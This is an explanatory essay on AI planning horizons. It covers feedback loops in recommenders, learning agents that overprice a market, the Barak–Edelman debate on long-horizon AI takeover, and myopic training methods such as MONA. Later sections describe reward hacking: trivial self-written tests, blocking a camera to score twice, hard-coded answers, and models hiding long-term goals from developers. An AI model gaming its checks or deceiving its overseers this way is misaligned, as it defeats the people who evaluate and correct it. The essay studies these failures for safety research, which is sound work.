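The agent in the five rooms doesn't change the rooms, but many AI systems change the people or things around them and then have to deal with the results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender could predict clicks more accurately by learning what its users like, or by changing the users so that they are easier to predict.

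Such shifts aren't always bad. A collision alarm is meant to prevent collisions, so a good one leads to fewer of them in its later data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a more worrying kind, the self-fulfilling feedback loop, in which a model's predictions lead to decisions that confirm them.

The recommender has an incentive to change its users, since doing so would increase its accuracy. But a myopic learner may not act on this incentive, because the benefit comes after the period it optimizes over. Krueger and colleagues call this a hidden incentive and wanted to know what would reveal it.

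#### A myopic agent playing against its past self

Their simplest test for reinforcement learning is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, the agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
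| Cooperate | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defect | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. With γ = 0, the agent should still defect, since the next step's reward is multiplied by zero.

Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards and the discount factor stayed the same, but in large populations the agents often cooperated.

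The essay *Partial Agency* helps explain the difference. Suppose one part of a neural network gives a slightly worse answer now to make a later question easier. That part receives the whole penalty for the worse answer, but every part that can answer the easier question benefits. Training therefore tends to weaken the part that gave the worse answer. Population-based training instead copies whole learners, so each learner benefits from its own earlier cooperation.

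The agents sometimes cooperated even when the outer loop compared them after every step. Krueger and colleagues suspect that the outer loop was picking up a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so its current reward tends to be higher. A simpler learning method with γ = 0 and no outer loop made the same mistake in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

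They also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the game at every step, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner came next. In most settings this brought cooperation back down to near its original level.

#### Recommenders and their users

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. With the outer loop, the recommender's predictions became accurate sooner, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those trained with the outer loop caused more change for the same accuracy. Swapping the learners between copies didn't help here. The simulation had these effects built in, so it shows that a change in training can strengthen them but doesn't measure how strong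 they are in reality.

A myopic recommender can also shift its users' tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who gradually adopt tastes that the recommender makes easier to satisfy. They compared a myopic recommender with one trained to maximize long-run engagement. Both moved users towards the same region of tastes, where users' choices were more predictable, but the far-sighted one had a much stronger effect.

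| How engagement with the chosen items is scored | Myopic | Far-sighted |
|---|---|---|
| By users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| By their original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| By the tastes they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

Users of the far-sighted recommender were more engaged, but the items they chose had no value when judged by their original tastes. A recommender with a short horizon still shifted users' tastes, though by less. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from shifting tastes, and they warn that not all real settings are like this.

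Field experiments show that recommenders can have lasting effects on people, but they don't show how far ahead the recommenders were optimizing. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on which party people identified with.

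Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after it was switched off. This may explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects.

In another experiment, a short-video platform tried to reduce late-night use by promoting clips of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and that engagement stayed higher for weeks afterward. Their explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. When those users responded to the campaign, the recommender trained on their responses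 and showed them more celebrity videos.

### Agents that overprice a market together

Short-sighted learners can together reach an outcome that none of them planned. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models a financial market with two such learners. The market maker decides how strongly purchases and sales move the price, and the market taker decides how much to trade. The two never communicate, and at each step each tries to increase the immediate expected value of its own cash and shares.

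The model assumes that trades take place at fair prices, so neither side expects to profit from the trade itself. What remains is the change in the value of the shares they already hold:

expected gain = expected price rise × shares held

If the maker holds 60 shares and the taker 40, an expected $1 rise in the share price is worth $60 to the maker and $40 to the taker. Foscari and colleagues split these gains into a shared part, worth $50 to each side, and a competitive part, which moves $10 from the taker to the maker.

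Suppose purchases and sales are equally likely, each purchase raises the price by 2%, and each sale lowers it by 1%. The price then grows about 0.5% per trade beyond what outside events justify, so it typically reaches twice the justified level after about 140 trades. Foscari and colleagues prove that learners making small, noisy improvements reach strategies with this kind of upward drift in finite time, as long as they make progress on average. In their simulations, purchases came to move the price strongly, while sales dwindled to nothing.

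A longer horizon would not remove the problem, because agents that maximize their long-run wealth have the same incentive. The total number of shares matters more. In a prediction market, every bet on an event has a matching bet against it, so the total is zero, the shared gain disappears, and the model predicts no mispricing.

Foscari and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept and don't expect real prices to rise forever. It leaves out forces that might push prices back down. It also values all shares at the latest price, even if the owners could never sell them all at that price.

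### When the steps add up and when they stall

In each of these processes, some score improved on the way to the distant result. A fitness valley interrupts that improvement. An agent with a value function can cross the valley, but only if it has already learned, from experience or a model, that something better lies on the other side.

Short-sighted steps can lead to some dangers more easily than others. A chain of purely myopic steps is unlikely to lead to scheming, because scheming has drawbacks at first and benefits only later. But a company could give an AI system one more decision to make each month, save money every time, and end up dependent on the system without anyone having planned it.

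The steps also need a consistent direction. A sequence of 10,000 steps that go left or right at random typically ends about 100 steps from where it began. If 60% of the steps go right, it ends about 2,000 steps away.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's traits grow when each new model is trained on text from the one before. They gave the first model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and it usually stayed the same or faded in later models. When the training text consisted of free-form documents, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. In one series trained on chat answers, a trait grew when the first model had 24 training examples and disappeared when it had 26.

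The trait grew much more reliably when each round continued from the latest model and trained it to prefer its own recent answers to those of the original model. When every round started again from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. A preference gives the chain a direction that copying alone does not, and continuing from the latest model preserves the gains. Growth often had unwanted side effects. Some models became repetitive, and one trained by simple copying ended up answering almost entirely in emojis associated with luck.

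Outside data can also stop a chain of short-sighted steps. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that learns from the outputs users choose, while the users' tastes drift towards what the model produces. With no other data, any kind of output can take over completely if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model and the users' tastes. If a large enough share of the training data comes from a fixed outside source, the system settles into the same state wherever it starts.

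In a simplified version with fixed tastes, suppose two kinds of output are equally common at first, and users' choices multiply the odds of one of them by 1.1 in each round. After 50 rounds, that kind makes up 99% of the output. If instead half the training data always comes from an outside source with equal amounts of both, its share levels off at about 52%.

A chain of short-sighted steps can also stall because there is too little information to take the next one. Luo and colleagues describe an "inaction zone" in which a recommender rarely shows a certain kind of video, so it gets few responses to it and has no basis for showing it more often. The sleep campaign pushed the recommender out of that zone. A myopic process may therefore stay harmless for a long time and then start to advance after a small outside intervention.

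### Who optimized the result

Counting bits doesn't show who or what optimized for a distant result, because the squirrel's oak scores the same as the forester's. A more useful test here is Flint's, which is to interfere with the process and see whether anything steers it back.

In the five rooms, the agent will find its way back to E if it is put in an earlier room. But because its steps follow the stored values, it also goes to E after the reward has moved, and it reaches the new place only once the learning process has updated those values. The agent's success in reaching a distant reward is therefore due mostly to whatever produced the values.

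Natural selection optimized the bacteria for resistance at each step, but not for the particular combination of five mutations. If the first few mutations had led to a different variant, one that any further single mutation would have made less resistant, selection would have kept the bacteria there. The final variant can therefore be extremely improbable even though it was never a target.

In the market, by contrast, if an outside event changes the agents' strategies so that overpricing stops, their learning brings it back, because both still gain from a higher price. The pair therefore optimizes for overpricing even though neither agent plans it. Whoever told the agents to maximize the value of their holdings gave them that shared interest, probably without wanting this result.

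Sometimes the best explanation may be that nobody optimized for the result. The experiment on X shows that the algorithm changed political opinions, but not that the algorithm or its designers gained anything from the change. The change could be a side effect of a feed built to hold people's attention.

One way to investigate is to break the link between a system's actions and its own later inputs. Krueger and colleagues did this by swapping learners between copies of a game. Cooperation fell sharply, which suggests that training had been exploiting the link. When they swapped learners between copies of the simulated news service, the shift continued. This result is harder to interpret because the copies had developed different groups of users, and they doubt that swapping suits such a setting.

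If the result is a side effect, an overseer may only need to remove its cause, although people who have already changed their minds may not change them back. If a score keeps rewarding the result and the overseer corrects the result only once, later steps will bring it back until someone changes the score.

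## Whether looking further ahead gives a decisive advantage

People fear AIs with long planning horizons partly because they think an AI able to plan years ahead would outmanoeuvre everyone who can't. Barak and Edelman dispute this in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), because they think the world is too chaotic for very elaborate long-range plans to pay off. They still expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, and they accept that someone may build an AI that pursues goals over many years.

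Barak and Edelman think most discussions make the wrong comparison by pitting an AI with long-term goals against humanity as it is today. People facing such an AI would have AI tools of their own, so an AI that could defeat humanity today might not defeat people with those tools. For people to lose control, AIs with long-term goals would have to be far more useful in several key areas than AIs with short-term ones. Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a program that has to meet a specification. A strategy to maximize a company's value over the next decade serves a long-term goal.

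### The argument from chaos

Barak and Edelman sketch a curve of how much skill it takes to predict an event as well as anyone could. The further in the future the event is, the more skill is needed, but only up to a point. Beyond that, the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than someone using a simple rule, such as expecting average weather for the season.

Weather forecasting is their main example. Forecasts have improved greatly over the decades, but accuracy still drops sharply with each extra day ahead, and heavy computation helps only over a range of days to weeks. They think economic forecasting is similar.

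The reason is that small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. Suppose that errors double every two days, and that a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches some limit E. If the error at the start is e, the forecast lasts

2 × log₂(E/e) days

If the starting error is a thousandth of the largest acceptable error, a forecast stays usable for about 20 days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately adds only another 20 days.

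| Reduction in the starting error | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 |
| 10 times | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 20 |
| 1,000,000 times | 40 |

If forecast errors double every two days, extending the forecast by a year would require a starting error about 10⁵⁵ times smaller. Errors in forecasting a company or a war would have a different doubling time, and may not have one at all. Wherever errors grow exponentially, each extra day of forecast multiplies the required precision by the same factor.

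Extra skill helps most at intermediate distances. If one forecaster's predictions last 20 days and another's last 40, both are useful on day 10 and neither is on day 60, so the better forecaster has an advantage only between days 20 and 40. One reader of the essay proposed amending the curve to reflect this, so that more distant predictions still require more skill, but the benefit of extra intelligence peaks at intermediate distances.

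Barak and Edelman add that long tasks are hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.004% of attempts get through 1,000 steps. This problem matters less when earlier steps give some sign of success, as they did in many of the games that Laidlaw and colleagues studied.

### Advisers and chief executives

Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this will raise the firm's market share, which people can check. An AI chief executive would be worth having only if it found strategies that could not be explained this way. Its plans would resemble a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after someone works through an enormous tree of moves and replies. The firm would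 have to follow the plan blindly for years before seeing any benefit.

They see little evidence that such strategies exist in business, and doubt that a board would trust one. A commenter on their blog objected that an AI needs to find only one such strategy, so they would have to show that none gives a large advantage. Another commenter questioned their division of jobs, since scientists also pursue long-term research programmes. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, had a plan for proving the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

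For evidence from people, Barak and Edelman use the cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave its recruits. The scores below are for men who later entered each occupation.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
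| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

One argument is that if fast, accurate reasoning were the key to long-term leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% in reasoning ability, about three standard deviations above average. Instead, leaders mostly score lower than doctors and lawyers, though many leaders earn more.

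Several readers replied that this is what we would expect if leaders also need charisma, experience and luck. If sixteen unrelated traits matter equally, and companies choose the top one in a thousand people by total score, the people they choose will average only 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on each trait. That is almost exactly the figure for heads of large firms. Each of them would still be better at the job with more of any one trait.

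The table also contains some evidence against the essay's argument, since the heads of larger firms score higher. Paul Christiano thought one could learn basically nothing from these data about the value of intelligence in long-term planning. Edelman agreed that this might be the weakest point in the essay. He added that even if smarter chief executives did better, advice from short-term AI might make up the whole difference. Barak accepted that nobody could rule out a sudden change at an IQ of 1,000, but saw no evidence for one.

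The leadership data give little support to either side, because they cover a narrow range of human ability and the dispute is about minds far outside that range.

### Growth and small advantages

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that the essay misapplies chaos theory. Weather stays within limits, so over time it settles into a stable pattern of variation and its starting conditions stop mattering. Resources and technology, however, have kept growing and are still far from any physical limit.

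Suppose two companies start equal. One grows by 12% a year and the other by 10%, and luck typically adds or removes about 10% each year, independently for each company. The faster-growing company has a 55% chance of being ahead after one year, 76% after thirty and 90% after a hundred. The winner is therefore easier to predict further ahead, unlike the weather.

Barak replied that such a future combines a trend, which a simple rule predicts about as well as anything can, with a chaotic part that amounts to noise in the long run. Kosoy answered that processes run on many timescales at once and that the faster ones act as controls on the slower ones, so a planner can start from the slow processes and work back to the fast ones.

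Kosoy seems right that chaos doesn't erase the effects of every early choice. But growth gives a far-sighted AI an advantage only if its opponents can't find or copy the better strategy. A growth rate of 12% shows up in the yearly accounts, so people with short-term AI could notice it and copy the strategy behind it. A strategy that loses money for ten years and then wins would be much harder for them to recognize.

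Other readers argued that even a small advantage in foresight could be decisive. An army that forecasts the weather one day further ahead than its enemy may choose a better moment to attack, and slightly better predictions of prices can make a trader rich. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) relays claims of large trading profits from AI forecasts, and its author believes these claims.

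A small advantage is worth more the more often one can use it. Someone who wins 51% of even-money bets has a 51% chance of being ahead after one bet, but about 98% after 10,000. A trader can make 10,000 one-day bets in a few years, but nobody can make 10,000 ten-year bets one after another. Trading profits are therefore evidence of an advantage over short horizons, where Barak and Edelman already expect AI to excel. In a single war or election, a small advantage decides the outcome only if the two sides are otherwise nearly equal.

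### Steering without a long forecast

An agent that can keep correcting its course doesn't need to predict all of it in advance. If errors double every two days, a year-long forecast needs about 183 extra bits of precision in its first measurement. By the data-rate theorem, a controller facing the same errors needs at least half a bit of feedback per day. This also totals about 183 bits over the year, but the controller can collect them gradually with crude instruments. It must also be able to push the system back on course, as a manager often can with a company but nobody can with the weather.

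This weakens the argument from chaos, because an outcome years away can be unpredictable and still be within someone's control. But it doesn't show that a long-term planner has an advantage, since people with short-term AI can correct their course too. Barak made a related point about self-driving cars, which he expected to get from New York to Los Angeles by breaking the trip into many short drives rather than by training on whole journeys with a reward only at the end.

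One reader argued that if an AI with a long-term goal can't predict which detailed plan will work, it should gather money and influence, which are useful in almost any future. It might then overpower people without planning better than they do. The authors asked why this would be more likely than a takeover by ambitious people with short-term AI, and suggested that the same defences, such as coordination and deterrence, might stop both.

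That answer depends on the short-term AIs staying on the human side. Christiano thought people would rely on them to contain other AIs. If alignment problems were widespread, they might instead side with the AIs they were meant to contain, though Christiano agreed that this assumes they have long-term goals themselves. They might acquire such goals when developers train them on tampering discovered weeks later. Kosoy added that it can be hard to tell a short-term system exactly what to defend. Barak thought hacking was fairly well specified, because one can check whether an attack works. Kosoy replied that a proof that software is secure does not rule out a flaw in the hardware, and that defences against biological attacks are even harder to verify.

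Another reader asked what the human chief executive would contribute. An AI could read every record of what Amazon's customers do, perhaps tens of millions of times as much information as Jeff Bezos could take in. If short-term AIs process these records and their reports practically determine the decision, together they amount to a long-term planner. Otherwise, a central AI that could absorb far more than a human should have an advantage. Barak and Edelman claim only that an AI chief executive would not dominate a human one as completely as chess programs dominate chess players. That leaves room for an advantage large enough to make firms hand over control.

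### AI forecasters and the best human forecasters

AI forecasters were too weak to test the argument when Barak and Edelman wrote, but that has changed. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

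In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. The next month *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the same benchmark. But its test used questions that had already been resolved, and *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of work by the forecasting platform Metaculus, warns that information about the answers can leak into such tests.

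In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically level with superforecasters. In early results on questions drawn from regular data series, such as economic statistics, seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable each year.

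Metaculus pits a team of the ten best AI forecasters against ten professionals. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to be significant, although four of the professionals still beat every individual AI. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), who had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with the best people, now thinks they are close.

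On some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current prediction market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 forecasters did worse than this price and none reliably beat it. Parity on those questions may therefore partly reflect how closely a system's forecasts follow the market price.

#### How far ahead the questions look

These results mostly concern the near future. A system joins ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submission, so a new entry's rank depends on events within weeks. Metaculus runs seasonal contests, so most of its questions probably concern events no more than a few months ahead. Barak and Edelman expected AI to do well at about this range, and parity at this range doesn't show whether AI's advantage would grow or shrink over ten years.

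Evidence about longer-range forecasting comes from human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields did equally well overall. Specialist knowledge may add little to forecasts about three years ahead, as the argument from chaos would suggest, or the superforecasters' general skill may have made up for knowing less about the subjects.

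Forecasts about AI give mixed evidence on whether better forecasters have much advantage over simple rules. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute drew a straight line through past AI scores and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, only a few months later than parity was actually announced. This fits Barak's view that simple rules capture long-run trends. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Errors that are always in the same direction aren't random, so a better forecaster could have avoided some of them.

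Planning also requires predicting what will happen if the planner takes a certain action. Alexander writes that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions in tests about a year earlier. Experts thought they were still behind top superforecasters in November 2026. An agent that corrects its course as it goes also needs to update its forecasts well as news arrives. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, notes that the benchmark doesn't test this skill and has only yes-or-no questions.

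### What would settle the question

It would be useful to compare weaker and stronger AI forecasters on the same kinds of question at one month, one year and five years. If Barak and Edelman are right, the gap between the forecasters should eventually close as the horizon lengthens. If the gap stayed wide at five years, their curve would be wrong for those questions. But a five-year question takes five years to resolve, and the models will be obsolete by then.

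Games let researchers test forecasts without waiting for real-world outcomes. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilization, to study forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to measure the effect of a decision.

The same method could test the dispute about planning. In the discussion of the essay, Barak suggested calling a strategy purely long-term if progress on short-term measures can't explain it. Researchers could let one AI play freely, restrict an equally capable one to moves that improve some measure people can check within a few turns, and vary the length and randomness of the games. If the restricted player kept up in long, noisy games, that would strongly support Barak and Edelman. If it fell further behind as the games got longer, their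 argument would fail at least for those games, although the real world is less predictable than any game. Simulated businesses run by AI would allow a similar test in a setting closer to the one they had in mind.

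## Whether short-sighted training keeps an AI short-sighted

If a long planning horizon makes an AI system dangerous, the obvious precaution is to train it only on the immediate results of its actions, which researchers call myopic training. This helps only if it leads to myopic cognition, meaning that the trained system chooses its actions by their immediate results.

Short-sighted training can't guarantee a short-sighted AI, because training responds to what a system does rather than why it does it. Suppose a manager pays two employees each evening according to that day's work. One wants the day's pay, while the other wants to run the company in ten years and works hard to win promotion. The manager sees the same good work from both and pays them the same. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on AI systems with very short horizons, adds that it isn't yet clear exactly what myopic cognition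 is.

Abram Demski's *IID vs Myopia* distinguishes two kinds of short-sighted agent. One ignores everything after the current episode, and the other values only the next reward, which amounts to a discount factor (γ) of 0. Suppose pressing a button gives an agent 1 point now and takes away 10 at the next step. An agent with γ = 0 always presses it. An agent that counts every reward in a 100-step episode refuses 99 times and presses only at the last step, when the loss falls outside the episode. If the episode lasts a month, this second agent has reason to plan up to a month ahead.

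*Open Problems with Myopia* uses a similar button, which earns the agent 1 point now but loses it 10 in the next episode. Refusing to press it resembles scheming, since the agent gives up reward now for more later. The essay argues that even an agent with no interest in later rewards might refuse. If the agent expects its predecessor to have reasoned the same way, its own refusal suggests that the predecessor refused too. The agent would then get 0 points, instead of the 1 − 10 = −9 it would get if both pressed. A commenter replied that standard training would teach reward-seeking agents not to cooperate like this, provided the training included similar enough situations. That seems right, because pressing earns 1 extra point whatever the predecessor did.

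### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built a short-sighted training method, which they call "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval" (*MONA*). It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an unwanted strategy earns high reward only through a combination of steps. For example, an agent might tamper with a sensor at one step and collect the reward many steps later.

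An agent trained on immediate reward alone has no reason to tamper with the sensor. But it also has no reason to take the early steps of a good plan, which often earn nothing. MONA therefore adds a second reward. At each step an overseer, who may be a person or another AI model, judges how useful the action is likely to be for the rest of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the discounted sum of rewards up to the end of the episode. At step i, MONA trains it to maximize only

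Rᵢ + Aᵢ

where Rᵢ is the immediate reward and Aᵢ is the overseer's approval of the current action. Later rewards and approvals drop out, so any foresight that this training rewards has to come from the overseer.

Suppose an agent can do a two-step task honestly or set up a hack in the first step.

| | Score for step 1 | Score for step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
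| Hack | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the hack because the hack's total reward is higher. MONA favours honest work because, in the first step, it compares only 0.8 for honest work with 0.7 for the hack. The overseer must find the hack's first step at least slightly less useful than the honest one, but doesn't have to detect the hack.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about what the agent has an incentive to control. The agent has an incentive to control something if directly controlling it would raise the quantity that training maximizes. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the incentive covers every state and reward from the current step to the end of the episode. Under MONA, it covers only the current state, reward and approval. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now. The theorem concerns only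 what training rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model might carry out multi-step hacks for some other reason.

### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that solved programming problems in two steps. First it wrote ten tests for a problem, each with an input and the correct output. Another model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for correctness, but wasn't told to check whether they covered the whole problem. Then the first model wrote the program. Its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed, with a small penalty for long programs.

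With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For a problem about counting items in a list, it might test only the empty list, where the answer is 0, and then write a program that always returns 0. Its programs passed its own tests but did badly on a separate set of good ones. MONA used the same scores, but the reward for the program didn't affect how the model learned to write tests. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's programs scored lower on its own tests and higher on the good ones.

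In the podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why MONA didn't produce trivial tests too, since a trivial test can be perfectly correct. Lindner thought the scoring model probably gave thorough tests higher scores, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team never ran the experiment with a score for correctness alone. MONA's success here may therefore depend on a small difference in scores, such as 0.8 versus 0.7. Lindner considers this realistic because a person would also find trivial tests odd.

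Another artificial feature of the experiment is that the researchers told Gemini it was a "bad programmer". Gemini could already program well, and they wanted to leave room for improvement. Lindner doesn't present the setup as a realistic way to build a coding agent, and above all wanted to see follow-up work in more realistic settings.

### The camera experiment

The camera experiment takes place on a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera that watches the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but an agent that blocks the camera's view can push in both. Pushing in the second box raises the agent's total score if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

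Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps of reward the agent took into account. Approval measured how promising each state would be for an agent that behaved as intended, and the researchers could make it less accurate by adding noise.

With perfect approval, a horizon of one step was enough for the agent to push in one box and stop. With noisy approval, it failed the task at short horizons, did what the designers wanted at intermediate ones, and blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes at long ones. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good results without hacking.

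The shortest horizon is therefore not always the best, because an agent with poor guidance has to look ahead a little to be useful. A safe range of horizons exists here because the hack takes longer to pay off than the task. If a hack paid off sooner than the honest solution, a horizon long enough for the task might also be long enough for the hack.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the published data for neural-network agents in the same environment. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. Agents trained with MONA hacked 0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

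Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. This overseer estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to the hack, and used the difference as approval. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that usually fails has few chances to hack. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of Heath's results come from single runs.

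### What MONA can't do

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) finds that current AI agents often hard-code solutions to the tests that check their work. Farquhar and colleagues reduced hard-coding in the programming task with their penalty for long programs. They argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, because an agent has fewer ways to mislead people within one step.

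Developers can choose how long a step lasts. In Lindner's example, an agent on a research task could work for an hour before someone judges its approach, instead of a day before someone judges the result. Lindner suggested using the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. A stronger or faster agent can do more in an hour, so the longest safe step probably gets shorter as agents improve. People who think the danger comes from an agent's strength or speed can accept all of MONA's results and still worry about what happens within a step.

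Another drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled top players at first but turned out to be brilliant, and MONA would have made it hard to learn.

Filan, who follows computer Go, replied that Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so expert overseers might have approved of it. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgements and seeing how far it surpassed that player. This would be a good test of how much MONA reduces a system's ability. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

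MONA's safety depends most on the choice of approval. If approval equalled γV(s′), the discounted value of the next state, the agent would maximize the quantity in Bellman's equation and learn the same hacks as under ordinary reinforcement learning. Approval protects people only if it excludes rewards the agent would get by means the overseer doesn't understand.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a frozen model finished the task. Multi-step hacking returned, because the agent learned to steer the frozen model. A prediction market could fail similarly, since traders might foresee that a hack would bring high reward and bet on it without telling the overseer about the hack. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that overseers instead predict an action's usefulness themselves, without watching what the agent does next.

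### How long-term goals might arise anyway

MONA's experiments test whether agents learn hacks that pay off within an episode, not whether they acquire beyond-episode goals, which concern events later than any that training rewarded. A model might acquire such a goal in several ways even if training rewards only short-term results.

#### Goals without a time limit

A goal may have no time limit unless something adds one. Carlsmith notes that a model trained to solve maths problems in five minutes may still care whether a problem gets solved after the five minutes are up. A model may also measure time in clicks or tokens rather than hours, so a limit of 100 clicks could last minutes in training but weeks in the outside world.

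The main objection is that training penalizes such a goal whenever it reduces reward. A model that spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem this century will score badly. Developers can also look for these goals. If a model may want gold coins for all time, they can offer it a choice between coins now and more coins later, and train it not to wait. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with a long-term goal might take the coins now to hide that goal.

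#### Imitating people who plan ahead

Language models first learn to predict text one token at a time, but many of the people who wrote that text were pursuing plans that took years, and a model that imitates them well may also imitate their plans. Farquhar and colleagues note that models trained to predict the next token can write coherent paragraphs, so myopic training doesn't rule out behaviour that makes sense over longer periods. They add that if developers give a model a consistent character, it may pursue reward hacks that reinforcement learning never encouraged.

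In favour of imitation, *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that a myopic imitator would never imitate badly now to make its job easier later. For instance, it wouldn't give someone an overly simple plan just to make that person's next actions easier to copy. This protects people from the imitator's own schemes, but not from far-sighted schemes it copies.

#### Rewards that contain a forecast

Suppose a programmer scores each new feature by how many users it will probably attract over the next year. A model can score well by making the same forecast and choosing the feature with the highest predicted number. The model is then choosing features for their effects over the next year, even though the programmer gives each score within minutes.

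MONA's approval also depends on a forecast. Filan asked Lindner about an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who imagined an AI writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, pictures the finished book and approves. But the book may be propaganda for AI, and the overseer may like the imagined version because it would persuade them or sell well.

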